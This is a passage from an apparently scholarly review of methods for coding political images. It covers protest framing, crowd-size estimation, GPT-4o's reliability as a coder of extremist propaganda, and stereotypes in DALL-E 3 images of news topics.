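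In the second stage, two people assigned each of the 245 pictures to the protest paradigm, solidarity or "other". They judged each picture as a whole, without knowing which outlet had published it. They agreed on 95.5 percent of pictures for the paradigm (kappa 0.87) and 91.8 percent for solidarity (kappa 0.81), which is high for ideological judgements, where coders often disagree. Neither coder belonged to the national or racial groups at the centre of the dispute. Kim and Chen see this as a protection against bias, but it also means that the labels may not match how Americans would read the pictures.

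The formula is a logistic regression. It adds up a weight for each feature to give the logarithm of the odds that a picture has the frame:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the frame. The exponential of a weight is an odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds when a feature is present. Kim and Chen fitted one formula for each frame and left out masked officials, who nearly always appeared with police. An asterisk marks odds ratios that are statistically significant at the 0.01 level.

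| Feature | Odds ratio, protest paradigm | Odds ratio, solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| Police present | 31.41* | 0.04* |
| Contestation between police and protesters | 43.32* | 0.12* |
| Solidarity action | 0.62 | 6.78* |
| Protesters present | 0.29 | 6.14 |
| Police holding a weapon | 1.02 | 3.44 |
| Colour contrast, per unit | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Colour saturation, per unit | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The odds ratio of 31.41 for police compares the odds of the protest paradigm, not its probability, so Kim and Chen are wrong to describe the frame as 31 times as likely. If a picture without police has a 5 percent chance of showing the frame, its odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 31.41 gives odds of 1.65 for a picture with police. That is a probability of 62 percent, about 12 times as high. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error implies that the true odds ratio could be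 anywhere from about 10 to about 100.

The strong effect of contestation is partly a result of the coding instructions. Kim and Chen told the coders to choose the protest paradigm when a picture emphasised confrontation, so a feature that records confrontation was bound to predict that choice. The effect of police is more informative because the coders' definition did not specifically mention police.

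The formula also has a version of the weakness that Kim and Chen wanted to avoid. If a picture shows officers kneeling beside marchers, with no clash, and GPT-4o records both police and a solidarity action, the two weights together still raise the odds of the protest paradigm almost twentyfold compared with a picture that has neither, and cut the odds of solidarity by about 70 percent. The formula adds up features separately, so it cannot account for police meaning something different when they kneel. A researcher could add a term for the combination, but 245 news photographs probably include too few such pictures to estimate it.

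The table omits weapons held by protesters because the study could not estimate their effect. The published odds ratio linking them to the protest paradigm is 94 million, with an enormous standard error. This usually happens when a feature is very rare and every picture that has it falls into the same category. The result neither supports nor contradicts the theory that weapons are central to the paradigm.

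In the third stage, Kim and Chen applied the two formulas to a second set of Black Lives Matter pictures from Google Images, again from 16 American outlets. They give the set's size as 1,536 in one place and 1,527 in another. To test the predictions, they had people label 200 of the pictures, 100 from each predicted frame. Precision is the share of a frame's predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of the frame's true cases that the formula found.

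| Frame | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest paradigm | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Solidarity | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The precision figures are convincing, but the recall figures are probably too high, because the test included only pictures that had already received one of the two labels. It therefore missed any pictures of clashes that the formulas gave neither label. There may be many of these, since Kim and Chen's later comparison of outlets covers only 1,173 pictures.

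In that comparison, solidarity was more common than the protest paradigm in left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets used the paradigm more than expected and left-wing outlets used solidarity more than expected, but the difference was small (the chi-square of 16.62 corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.12). An earlier study, Kim and Bas's *Seeing the Black Lives Matter Movement Through Computer Vision?*, also examined outlets' political leanings, using more than 9,000 pictures that American news media had posted on Facebook. Its software grouped the pictures into ten themes without any frames given in advance, and the themes overlapped with the main types that human coders had found.

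Kim and Chen's result is a useful baseline. If a generator mostly draws Black Lives Matter marchers with linked arms and no police, it may only be reproducing the balance in recent American news pictures. To call that a left-wing skew, an auditor would need to know how the same generator draws right-wing protests and how the news shows them. Kim and Chen studied a single movement, so their baseline doesn't include news pictures of right-wing protests.

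### Counting a crowd

Crowd size is politically sensitive because people take it as a sign of popular support. It is also difficult to measure. Police and organisers often publish very different figures, and many protests have no reliable figure.

Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld (2018), in *Image as Data*, estimated crowd size from social media. Their software found geolocated protest photographs on Twitter, detected the faces in them, and added up the faces for each place and day. For the 2017 Women's March in the United States, the logarithm of this sum correlated at 0.76 with the logarithm of the reported attendance. The method also worked for the 2016 and 2017 protests against South Korea's president Park Geun-hye, where the face counts followed the police's figures more closely than the activists'. Steinert-Threlkeld, Chan and Joo later used pictures to estimate the daily size and violence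 of protests in 24 cities in five countries.

A correlation of 0.76 means that the face count accounts for a little over half of the variation in logged attendance. That is enough to distinguish a large march from a small one, but not to determine how many people came. The measure averaged 28.24 in the South Korean data and 6.24 in the Hong Kong data, and the protests in both places were far larger than that.

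The method also depends on adding up the faces in many photographs. More people take and post pictures of a large march, so the sum would rise even if every photograph showed the same number of faces. Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld's analysis suggests that the number of faces per photograph measures something other than crowd size. When they used one day's pictures to explain the size of the next protest, more faces per photograph were associated with smaller protests.

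The auditor decides how many pictures to generate, so only the number of faces in each picture is left to use. The 0.76 does not measure how well that number reflects the size of the crowd.

Counting faces can be a poor way to measure crowd size, even in a real photograph. Broad Street Review's *A fake photo of Philly's No Kings 3 march went viral* includes a genuine picture taken inside the march that shows hundreds of people from behind, and a face count would miss most of them. Generated crowds add further problems because distant faces may be smudged or the same face may appear several times. Viewers still see a figure with a smudged face as a person, so a count that skips such figures underestimates the crowd. Repeated faces are less of a problem. If the aim is to measure how large the crowd looks, each copy should count, and the repetition should be recorded in a separate variable for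 image errors.

Such errors matter most when they affect one side more than the other. If a generator tends to show left-wing rallies in daylight at eye level and right-wing rallies at night from a distance, face detection will fail more often on the right-wing pictures. The auditor would then find a difference in crowd size that comes largely from lighting and camera distance.

Broad crowd-size categories avoid some of this difficulty. Won and colleagues asked whether a scene held more than about 20 or more than about 100 people, which a coder can judge without seeing any faces. About 73 percent of their protest pictures exceeded the first threshold and 25 percent exceeded the second. But the top category includes both a crowd of 150 and a crowd of 50,000, and an image generator can produce either equally easily. An audit would need more categories for large crowds and a variable for density.

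### When viewers see an altered crowd

In *Seeing is Deceiving?*, Scholz and Weidmann (2025) tested whether AI-altered pictures affect people's estimates of a protest's size. They used a generative image model to enlarge or shrink the crowds in social media pictures of real protests, including one in Chile on 25 October 2019. Participants looked at a series of pictures and estimated the size of the protest. Those who saw enlarged crowds gave higher estimates than those who saw the originals, and those who saw reduced crowds gave lower ones.

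The experiment supports treating crowd size as part of a picture's framing, because changing the crowd changed what viewers believed about the event. It does not show that viewers became more sympathetic to the protesters. A viewer who already dislikes a movement might find a huge crowd alarming. The pictures were edited photographs with real streets and buildings behind the crowd, and viewers might react differently to a fully generated scene.

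People already use such pictures in political disputes. After a London rally called "Unite the Kingdom", the far-right activist Tommy Robinson told his supporters that they had come "in our millions", while the police estimated 60,000. The Guardian Nigeria reported that several pictures of enormous crowds circulating online were AI-generated or came from old footage. The fake picture of the No Kings march in Philadelphia exaggerated the crowd at a protest against Donald Trump. Broad Street Review, which supported the march, warned that sharing such pictures helps the movement's opponents. In both cases people used AI to make their own side look bigger, so these examples don't show how a generator draws a crowd when the prompt does not mention its size.

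### From real photographs to generated ones

Won and colleagues, Kim and Chen, and Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld all built and tested their measures on real photographs. No published audit seems to have applied the two protest frames, the violence scores or the face counts to AI images generated from political prompts. *Pixels of Prejudice* examines the framing of news images made by OpenAI's DALL-E 3, but it is a broader analysis of seven topics.

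The closest technical test has a different purpose, which is to let researchers study protests without exposing the people in the photographs. In *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis*, Archbold, Hassan and colleagues (2026) trained StyleGAN3, an older kind of image generator that works from labels instead of a written prompt, on the pictures Won and colleagues had collected. For every real picture, they then generated an artificial one with the same labels, such as "police", "fire" and "more than 100 people".

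To check whether the generated images still matched their labels, a classifier was trained on them and tested on real photographs. For most features, it did only slightly worse than a classifier trained on real photographs. Results for the two crowd-size labels depended more than the others on whether the generator had first been trained on a collection of crowd photographs.

That first round of training on crowds also made the faces in the artificial pictures harder to detect, probably because the generator had learned to draw dense crowds from far away, with faces too small or blurred for the software to find. If so, the version with the most training on crowds would get the lowest face counts, which is the error an audit must avoid. The pictures were only 256 by 256 pixels, and current generators draw far better faces. But the problem probably remains at the back of a very large crowd,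 where each face has only a few pixels in any system.

Archbold and colleagues tested whether artificial pictures can train software to recognise features in real ones. An audit instead needs a coder that works on real pictures to stay accurate on generated ones. Kim and Chen say that researchers must re-establish reliability whenever they apply the method to new material, and GPT-4o did agree less well with human coders on pictures from extremist magazines.

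For generated protests, this means having people code a random sample from each generator and each political side, and checking whether the software makes the same errors on both sides. Colour needs particular care because, in Kim and Chen's formula, each additional unit of contrast multiplies the odds of the protest paradigm by 1.05. If a generator's usual style has 20 more units of contrast than news photographs, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, even with no change in political content. Mirrored prompts remove most of this problem if the generator draws both sides in the same style.

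*Computer Vision for Protest Analysis* (Scholz, 2025) gives another reason to recalibrate. It examined more than 140,000 social media pictures from ten countries and about 22,000 more from 13 protest episodes in particular cities. People, flags and signboards were important in protest pictures generally, but other features varied between countries and episodes. Kim and Chen's list omits flags and signs. That may suit Black Lives Matter marches in the United States, but in pictures of a nationalist rally or an independence movement, the flags may be the most political element.

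## Extremist magazines: human coders compared with an AI coder

GPT-4o agreed closely with the people who coded Kim and Chen's protest photographs, but El Damanhoury and colleagues gave the model a much harder task. They had it code 7,292 pictures that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State (ISIS) published in English and Arabic magazines and newsletters between 2009 and 2020, about half from each group, and compared its answers with those of trained human coders. The variables follow the levels of Rodriguez and Dimitrova's scheme, so the comparison shows at which levels the model could replace a human coder.

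### Thirteen coders and a rule for cultural disagreements

The 13 coders came from Egypt, Afghanistan, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Poland, Vietnam and the United States, and all had doctorates or graduate training. The three who built the codebook in the pilot were from Egypt and the United States. They met every week to review the pictures they had coded differently. When a difference was cultural, the team used the Middle Eastern reading, because the groups' main audience was Middle Eastern.

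After oral and written training, the human coders reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.91 across 15 variables (range 0.86 to 0.96). A third coder settled the remaining disagreements. Agreement was about as high for symbols (0.91) as for objects and people (0.92) and style (0.90), partly because the codebook defines each symbol as a list of visible things. Under religion, for example, coders looked for a raised index finger, someone reading the Quran, prayer, the pilgrimage to Mecca or a shrine. None of the 15 variables belongs to the ideological level, so the 0.91 does not cover any judgement of whose interests a picture serves.

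### How well GPT-4o matched the coders

El Damanhoury and colleagues sent GPT-4o one picture at a time, without its caption or surrounding text. The prompt listed the categories for 14 variables, and the model had to return a number for each variable in a single answer. The researchers gave the model no worked examples and did not revise the prompt after looking at the model's mistakes.

| Variable | Kappa between people | Raw agreement, GPT-4o and people | Alpha, GPT-4o and people |
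|---|---|---|---|
| **Objects and people (denotative)** | | | |
| Number of people | 0.93 | 83% | 0.76 |
| Destruction | 0.92 | 92% | 0.72 |
| Flags | 0.93 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Military role | 0.92 | 73% | 0.51 |
| Leaders | 0.91 | 83% | 0.26 |
| Death | 0.93 | 65% | 0.06 |
| **Style (stylistic)** | | | |
| Posture | 0.96 | 72% | 0.62 |
| Eye contact | 0.92 | 69% | 0.54 |
| Facial expression | 0.89 | 74% | 0.52 |
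| Distance | 0.87 | 59% | 0.43 |
| Camera angle | 0.88 | 76% | 0.36 |
| **Symbols (connotative)** | | | |
| Religion | 0.88 | 88% | 0.42 |
| State-building | 0.91 | 67% | 0.30 |
| About to die | 0.94 | 94% | 0.11 |

The article reports these results inconsistently. The alphas above come from its table, but its text gives about 0.40 to 0.60 for people, destruction, leaders and flags, 0.20 to 0.40 for the stylistic variables, 0.05 to 0.10 for state-building, and often close to zero for the other two symbolic variables. The table is more likely to be right, because the article later uses the table's 0.54 when discussing eye contact. The "balanced accuracy" the text gives for military role and death also matches the table's raw agreement, which suggests that someone mixed up the columns.

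On either set of figures, GPT-4o was not reliable enough to replace the coders. Only destruction and the number of people pass Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.67, and nothing reaches 0.80. El Damanhoury and colleagues conclude that the model did best on objects and people and worse on style, but the table's alphas average 0.49 at both levels. The model coded posture better than it coded leaders or death. Only the symbols are clearly lower, averaging 0.28.

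### Captions, prompts and rare categories

The most convincing explanation for the gap is that the human coders also read the captions and surrounding text, so they could tell whether a man with a rifle was fighting for the group or against it. GPT-4o could only infer this from his uniform. Captions often name the person shown, so they probably mattered even more for identifying leaders. The "certain death" category of "about to die" images requires accompanying text that confirms the death, so nobody could code it properly from the picture alone.

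It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from what the model failed to see. Having some human coders also work without the text would have been a useful control.

Text can supply much of the information used in this kind of coding. In *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026), an AI system answered questions about videos from a document that combined metadata, a transcript and descriptions of the frames. Its average kappa with human annotators was 0.40 both with and without the frame descriptions. A fairly small model wrote those descriptions, so a better one might have added more. Generated images come without captions, so neither human nor AI coders would have accompanying text to draw on in an audit.

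The human coders also differed from GPT-4o in using cultural knowledge to interpret the images. For instance, GPT-4o could detect cigarettes and bottles of alcohol, but coders who knew ISIS recognised them as contraband that its morality police had seized.

The prompt probably caused some of the disagreement. For military role, GPT-4o had to distinguish members of "group A", with ISIS as the example, from members of other armed groups. Nearly half of the pictures came from al-Qaeda magazines, and the prompt did not make clear how to classify the al-Qaeda fighters in them.

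The questions about death were worse. "About to die" includes presumed death, where weapons or destruction merely imply a lethal risk. Suppose a picture shows a fighter posing with a rifle. No death is visible, so the obvious answer to the question about death is "no death present". The prompt then required the model to answer "not applicable" for "about to die", although the rifle might qualify as presumed death. Conversely, under another rule, a picture coded as "about to die" could not also be coded as "no death present", but the model had to answer the question about death first. It may therefore have failed to code such pictures as "about to die" even when it recognised the rifle.

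El Damanhoury and colleagues also blame rare categories, which they say limited the model's exposure to positive cases. Rarity does lower alpha, as with the rarely seen flag. But GPT-4o wasn't trained on these pictures, so it can't have learned less because they contained few examples.

It is also uncertain how rare the symbols were. The article reports that symbolic categories had very few positive cases, but also that the about-to-die theme appeared in 75 percent of the groups' images. These statements can't both be true of the codes it compared. Raw agreement of 94 percent gives an alpha as low as 0.11 only if one answer makes up about 97 percent of all the codes.

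### Why Kim and Chen's figures were higher

Kim and Chen obtained kappas between 0.75 and 1.00 from the same model. Their task differed in several ways.

| | Kim and Chen | El Damanhoury and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Black Lives Matter protests in American news | propaganda of two extremist groups |
| Variables coded by GPT-4o | 6 | 14 |
| Type of answer | yes or no, except for weapons | up to ten categories, plus "unclear" |
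| Runs per picture | 20 in validation, most frequent answer used | 1 |
| Pictures compared with human codes | 40 | 3,077 to 7,192, depending on the variable |

Agreement between the model and the human coder probably depends a good deal on the type of answer a question allows. A yes-or-no question such as "Are there police in this picture?" has only one wrong answer. The question about state-building had ten options: social services, law enforcement, maps, markets, passports, landscapes, pledges of allegiance, other propaganda, a mixture or none of these. If the model chose "markets" and the coder chose "social services", this counted as a disagreement, even though both answers are signs of a functioning state.

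Kim and Chen asked GPT-4o only about people, objects and actions, not about camera angle, gaze or facial expression, so their results don't show whether it handles those variables well.

Voting probably explains little of the difference, because Kim and Chen's 20 runs already agreed well with one another. A small validation sample does not in itself raise kappas either. The likely causes are therefore the simpler questions, the missing captions and the more familiar subject. Neither study can separate their effects. Doing so would require asking the model yes-or-no questions about the extremist pictures and comparing the results with those from the original prompt.

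### Flags, suits and symbols in posts from Congress

Qi and Ling (2026), in *Perceive, Refine, Reason*, built a different kind of AI coder and applied it to 103,920 pictures that members of the US Congress posted on Facebook between June and November 2024. It runs three programs in sequence. The first takes a phrase such as "podium" and draws a box around anything that might match. The second traces the outline of the object inside the box, so researchers can measure how much of the picture a flag fills. The third, GPT-4.1 mini, a small vision-language model from OpenAI, accepts, rejects or relabels each object. In one case it rejected a supposed American flag because it was the flag of the Dominican Republic.

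To test the system, two people marked nine visual indicators by hand in 105 randomly chosen pictures. Only three of the nine worked well enough to use.

| Indicator | Objects marked by hand | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US flag | 39 | 79% | 85% |
| Podium | 14 | 80% | 57% |
| Suit | 106 | 94% | 41% |

Qi and Ling dropped the other six, which were ties, solo speakers, military subjects, official symbols, symbols of organisations and symbols of politicians. For the last two, the system found almost none of the objects that the human coders had marked.

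This resembles El Damanhoury and colleagues' result for symbols, but it is weaker evidence about vision-language models. GPT-4.1 mini could judge only the objects that the first program had found, so it could not recognise the symbols that program missed. The six discarded indicators also had only 61 marked objects in total.

Among the usable indicators, the flag showed a clear party difference. It appeared in 42.7 percent of Republicans' pictures and 34.6 percent of Democrats', and Republicans' flags filled more of the picture on average (4.9 percent compared with 3.9). Qi and Ling assume that the system misses flags equally often for both parties, since its input doesn't include who posted a picture. But larger flags are easier to detect, so the system may find a greater share of the Republican ones and exaggerate the gap. Checking this would require separate error rates for each party,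 and 105 pictures are too few to estimate them.

### Newer models as coders of emotion

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results may be a poor guide to how newer models perform. No published study seems to have tested a 2026 frontier model with El Damanhoury and colleagues' codebook, or with any comparable codebook for political symbols. The closest recent tests concern emotion.

Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven fairly small open-weight models on 2,500 AI-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each face for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7. The experts agreed little, with an average kappa of 0.20, weighted to penalise large disagreements more. For one portrait, one expert rated relief 7 and two rated it 0. Hallmen and colleagues therefore focused on the five emotions with the most agreement,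 including anger and amusement, for which the average kappa was 0.47.

When the models wrote out a list of emotions with ratings, their agreement with individual experts on those five averaged 0.43. The researchers then asked about one emotion at a time ("Does this face express anger?") and used the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of its written answer. Agreement rose to 0.55, and all eleven models matched an individual expert better than a second expert did. About half of the gain came from asking about each emotion separately.

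GPT-4o had to write 14 codes in one answer, so El Damanhoury and colleagues' method may have understated what the model could do. A different method would probably improve the results only modestly, because the gain that Hallmen and colleagues found on real photographs of posed expressions was small and varied between models. Even 0.55 is well below 0.67, and beating a second expert means less when the experts disagree so often.

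In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models which emotion a picture would evoke most strongly in viewers. They compared the answers with existing ratings from about 40 to 70 people per picture. On one set of photographs, GPT-5.4 scored 83 percent and its predecessor GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on a version of the F1 score that gives common emotions more weight. Newer models did not always score highest. On 480 AI-generated pictures, the open-weight Gemma 3 had the best score, 75 percent, and reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, lost the lead they had on the photographs.

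GPT-5.4 still had difficulty with anger, with an F1 score of 18 percent on one set of photographs and zero on another. These scores are uncertain because the sets contain only 22 and 7 pictures that mainly made viewers angry, but a study of political pictures can hardly leave anger out.

### What high human agreement proves

Researchers usually treat human codes as the correct answers when they test an AI coder. High agreement between human coders, which makes this seem reasonable, depends heavily on the task. El Damanhoury and colleagues' coders reached a kappa of 0.89 on facial expression, while the psychology experts reached only 0.20 across 40 emotions. The first group had trained together and mainly had to decide whether an expression was positive, negative or unclear. A researcher can nearly always raise agreement by training coders longer and giving them fewer choices. This improves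 reliability but not necessarily validity, which is whether the codes measure what the researcher wants to know.

El Damanhoury and colleagues wanted to know what the groups were communicating to their followers, so it makes sense to settle cultural disagreements by preferring the reading of people who know the culture. Muslim researchers on the team recognised the raised index finger as a sign of belief in one God, which other coders could easily have missed. But once the team had chosen a reading and trained everyone in it, the kappa of 0.91 could show only that the coders applied it consistently.

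This reading also may not have been right for every picture. About 54 percent of the pictures appeared in the English-language magazines, many of whose readers may have lived outside the Middle East. When GPT-4o disagreed with the coders about a symbol, it may sometimes have given an answer that one of those readers would have given.

Disagreement between viewers is easier to see in American politics. In *Decoding Visual Sentiment of Political Imagery*, Gasparyan and Sirotkina (2024) had survey participants rate 816 pictures of immigration on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated, among other things, whether a picture showed its subject negatively or positively and whether the people in it seemed dangerous or harmless. The researchers averaged the ratings for each party and labelled averages of 3 or less as negative and 5 or more as positive.

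| Number of pictures | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Subject shown in a negative light | 32 | 212 |
| Subject shown in a positive light | 83 | 57 |
| People seem dangerous | 20 | 77 |
| People seem harmless | 303 | 109 |

The remaining pictures fell in the middle. Averaging over all participants would put many of the disputed pictures there too, making them look neutral even though the two parties saw them differently. Using coders from only one party would not reveal the disagreement.

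Respondents from the two parties differed on some questions, but they gave similar ratings when Gasparyan and Sirotkina asked whether the people in a picture looked vulnerable or safe and whether the picture represented the event accurately. A researcher can therefore first test a codebook on people from both parties, then combine their answers where they agree and report them separately where they don't.

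So far there is little reason to think that a vision-language model can replace coders from both parties by answering as a Democrat and then as a Republican, although this would be cheaper. Nowicki and colleagues tried something similar when they gave models a real participant's age, sex, country and emotional state and asked them to predict that person's ratings. The extra information had only small and inconsistent effects. They did not test party affiliation, which may work better on political pictures.

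## News topics drawn by DALL-E 3: poverty, migration, protest, terrorism and Gaza

Most of the codebooks described so far were designed for photographs. In *Pixels of Prejudice*, Menna Elhosary applied visual framing theory to an image generator, OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In August 2024 she used 300 prompts to generate 1,200 pictures on seven news topics: poverty, migration, social movements, global health, economic instability, terrorism and the Gaza war. Of the pictures coded for tone, 55 percent had a negative frame, 25 percent a positive frame and 19.9 percent a neutral frame. The study gives many examples, but its percentages depend a good deal on how she arrived at the prompts.

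### Neutral, framed and counter prompts

Elhosary planned ten prompts for each topic. Five were neutral prompts, such as "refugee", "protestor" and "poor person", which gave no demographic details and did not describe a scene. The other five were framed prompts, which described a scene a journalist might want, such as "refugees fleeing in a small boat" or "protestor confronting armed police". She asked for four pictures per prompt.

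Some of the neutral prompts use negative terms, such as "slum", "hostages" and "terror bombing". Even a fair picture of hostages would probably be negative. Elhosary accepts that the distressing topics explain part of the images' negativity.

The 70 planned prompts produced less than a quarter of the pictures. The rest came from 230 counter prompts, which Elhosary wrote in response to stereotypes she saw in earlier pictures. One chain began with "poor person", which gave four distressed Black men. She tried "poor Western person", but the people still looked distressed. "Poor resilient Western person" again gave only men, so she asked for a "poor woman" and got distressed Black women. "Poor Western happy woman" made the women absurdly cheerful. "Poor Western resilient woman" gave pictures she considered balanced. She then replaced "Western" with "Arab" and "Asian" to see whether those pictures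 would also be balanced.

This method is good for finding out which stereotypes persist despite correction, and it resembles what a careful picture editor might do. But it is poor for estimating how often stereotypes occur, because one that persists through five corrections adds more pictures to the sample than one that disappears after the first.

### What the coders recorded

The coders described each picture as a whole, recording gender, age, ethnicity, skin colour, body type and hair, whether the setting was urban, suburban or rural, and whether cultural symbols such as traditional dress were present. They also coded two framing variables, tone and role. Tone was positive if people looked strong, hopeful or resilient, negative if they looked like victims or seemed helpless, and neutral if they appeared in everyday settings without strong emotion. Role was active if people were doing something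 and passive if something was being done to them.

To test reliability, the coders recoded 120 pictures, and Scott's pi ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. Scott's pi corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha, and the two are almost equal with two coders and 120 pictures. Agreement is therefore high, although Elhosary doesn't report a value for each variable. If the 120 pictures included complete sets of four from the same prompt, they may have shown only about 30 different scenes.

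The tone variable runs from helpless to resilient and has no separate category for people who look threatening. This gap matters for political pictures because showing refugees as victims may encourage viewers to support admitting them, while showing them as a menace may do the opposite. If coders put both kinds of picture under "negative", the variable doesn't distinguish between them.

The codebook also leaves out nearly all of the stylistic level. It has no entries for camera angle, distance or eye contact, so the study can't show whether DALL-E 3 used them differently for different groups.

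### Results by topic

These percentages come from Elhosary's counts, and each one covers only the pictures that have a code for that variable.

| Topic | Prompts | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Passive role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 36 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 36% |
| Economic instability | 40 | 86% | 11% | 3% | 78% |
| Gaza war | 35 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 89% |
| Poverty | 46 | 69% | 31% | 0% | 93% |
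| Migration and refugees | 49 | 59% | 41% | 0% | 97% |
| Social movements | 60 | 13% | 2% | 85% | 7% |
| Global health | 34 | 10% | 34% | 56% | 18% |
| All topics | 300 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 55% |

The results differed greatly by topic. Pictures of social movements made up 70 percent of all the positive pictures, and without that topic the positive share falls from 25 to 9 percent. The overall share therefore depends on how many prompts Elhosary wrote about protests.

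According to Elhosary, DALL-E 3 generally showed protest as resistance and made non-Western protests slightly more tense. In group scenes, men usually led while women held signs in the background. Elhosary's codebook defines a favourable picture differently from Kim and Chen's, so these pictures may not be the opposite of the protest paradigm that Kim and Chen measured in news photographs, even though they look like it at first. Elhosary's coders marked people as positive if they looked strong, as a crowd pushing against a police line can. Kim and Chen would assign that picture to the protest paradigm.

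In the pictures of poverty, the most common ethnicity was Black (36 of the 76 pictures coded for ethnicity). Western people more often appeared as unemployed. Elhosary interprets this as presenting poverty as a temporary setback in the West and a permanent condition elsewhere. When she asked for a poor family standing in a food line, DALL-E 3 first drew dark-skinned people in tattered clothes. When she added the word "hopeful", it drew well-groomed people with lighter skin and blue eyes. She concludes that the pictures present people who meet European standards of beauty as more deserving of compassion.

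The change is striking, but it comes from only one pair of prompts. She would have needed to run both versions many times to show that "hopeful" caused the change in skin colour. It would also help to try other positive words, and to add "hopeful" to prompts about people who aren't poor.

For terrorism, Elhosary reports that Middle Eastern people were consistently the attackers and Western people often the victims. Prompts for Western terrorists produced less threatening figures, some of whom still wore a keffiyeh, the checked Arab headscarf. This is probably the study's clearest example of ideological framing, but the counts can't confirm it. When the prompt didn't specify ethnicity, the coders recorded 16 terrorism pictures as Western and 16 as Arab. The codebook has only one row per picture, so if a picture showed an Arab gunman and Western hostages, the coders couldn't record that the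 gunman was Arab and the hostages Western. Coding each person separately would solve this.

In the Gaza pictures, Israeli soldiers had advanced weapons, Hamas fighters were often masked and looked less assertive, and civilians and Israeli hostages appeared as helpless victims. It isn't obvious which side this favours, because viewers can see superior weapons as a sign of competence or of brutality. Some of the difference between the sides comes from the roles that the prompts gave them. There were prompts for an Israeli hostage and for civilians in Gaza, but none for a Palestinian prisoner or for Israeli civilians under rocket fire. Theodosiou, Papa and Markou's *Visualizing conflict* examined pictures of the same war from DALL-E and a second generator, DeepAI, but only 28 in total.

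### Four nearly identical pictures

Elhosary noticed that the four pictures from each prompt usually showed the same kinds of people in the same composition. Pictures from the same prompt are therefore far from independent, which affects every statistic in the study.

Her pooled totals for gender, tone and role fit this description. They are all multiples of four, as they would be if the pictures from one prompt always received the same codes. But many of the counts for individual topics, such as the 191 positive protest pictures, are not multiples of four. The topic counts therefore probably contain some errors, and small differences between topics shouldn't be taken seriously.

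The gender result can be used to check how much the repetition matters. Where the prompt left gender open, 624 pictures showed men and 212 showed women. Elhosary compared these counts with an even split of 418 each:

chi-square = (624 − 418)² / 418 + (212 − 418)² / 418 = 203

This calculation treats all 836 pictures as independent. For data that come in groups, statisticians use a smaller, effective sample size:

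effective sample size = number of pictures / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of pictures per prompt and r is the correlation between pictures from the same prompt. With four identical pictures, m is 4 and r is 1, so the 836 pictures count as 209 independent pictures. Chi-square falls to about 51, still far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 0.05 level.

Even 209 overstates the number of independent prompts, because the prompts in one chain resemble one another. But a three-to-one split would be statistically significant with only 16 independent prompts, so the surplus of men is very unlikely to be due to chance. Results for smaller groups are less certain. The 32 terrorism pictures coded for ethnicity came from about eight prompts, too few to say much.

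Elhosary used the same kind of test for ethnicity. Of 488 pictures, 59.8 percent showed Western people, 26.2 percent Arab or Middle Eastern, 9.8 percent Black and 4 percent Asian. The test compares these shares with an even split of 25 percent each. Neither the world nor any country has such a population, so we learn very little from a significant result.

### Why the pictures were so similar

Elhosary attributes the repetition to biases in the training data. There are at least two other possible explanations.

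The first possibility is that DALL-E 3 had such a strong default for some prompts that even four independent pictures would look alike. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), which ran each of four prompts 400 times on two newer generators, shows how much defaults can vary. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99.2 percent of the pictures for "a human being" and 63.7 percent of those for "a person". At those rates, four independent pictures would all show men almost every time for "a human being" and about one time in six for "a person". A researcher who sees four men therefore can't tell whether the default is near-total or moderate.

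The second is prompt rewriting. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed ones before passing them to DALL-E 3. Elhosary used a premium account, which suggests she worked through ChatGPT. If ChatGPT wrote one detailed description and DALL-E 3 drew it four times, the four pictures would share whatever the description specified and vary less than pictures drawn from different descriptions.

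According to the same document, DALL-E 3 could produce very similar pictures for a vague prompt when OpenAI's measures to increase diversity weren't working. In one example, the wording of a request for two bank employees bypassed those measures. Elhosary kept her own prompts and notes but doesn't report the rewritten prompts, so her data can't distinguish between the explanations. An auditor could do so by starting a new conversation for every picture and saving each rewritten prompt.

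Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) used far larger samples in *GLEaN*, generating more than 1,000 pictures for each of 40 prompts with Stable Diffusion XL, an open model. The prompts included "a refugee", "an immigrant" and "a homeless person". They aligned the faces and took the median colour at each point to make one composite portrait per prompt. Portraits of groups they classed as marginalised or criminal had darker skin than portraits of white-collar workers. The type of group accounted for 59 percent of the variation in skin tone.

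This supports Elhosary's finding that DALL-E 3 associated hardship with darker skin, and suggests that the association isn't unique to one system. But a composite loses most of the advantage of a large sample. If 60 percent of the pictures show men, the median face will probably look like a man's. Software classified only six of the 40 composites as women, but women may have appeared in more than 15 percent of the pictures.

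### How counter prompts affect the percentages

Counter prompts could make the pooled results more positive or more negative. Elhosary's requests for "resilient" people made positive pictures more likely, but when a stereotype persisted, further attempts to remove it produced more negative pictures.

A further complication is that Elhosary did not count a trait as a bias if the prompt had asked for it. If she requested a resilient refugee, for example, the rule excluded a positive tone from the coding, but a picture of a helpless refugee still counted as negative. The results could therefore omit successful counter prompts while including failed ones. This may explain why the table has no positive pictures for poverty or migration, although she reports that "resilient" produced determined-looking refugees.

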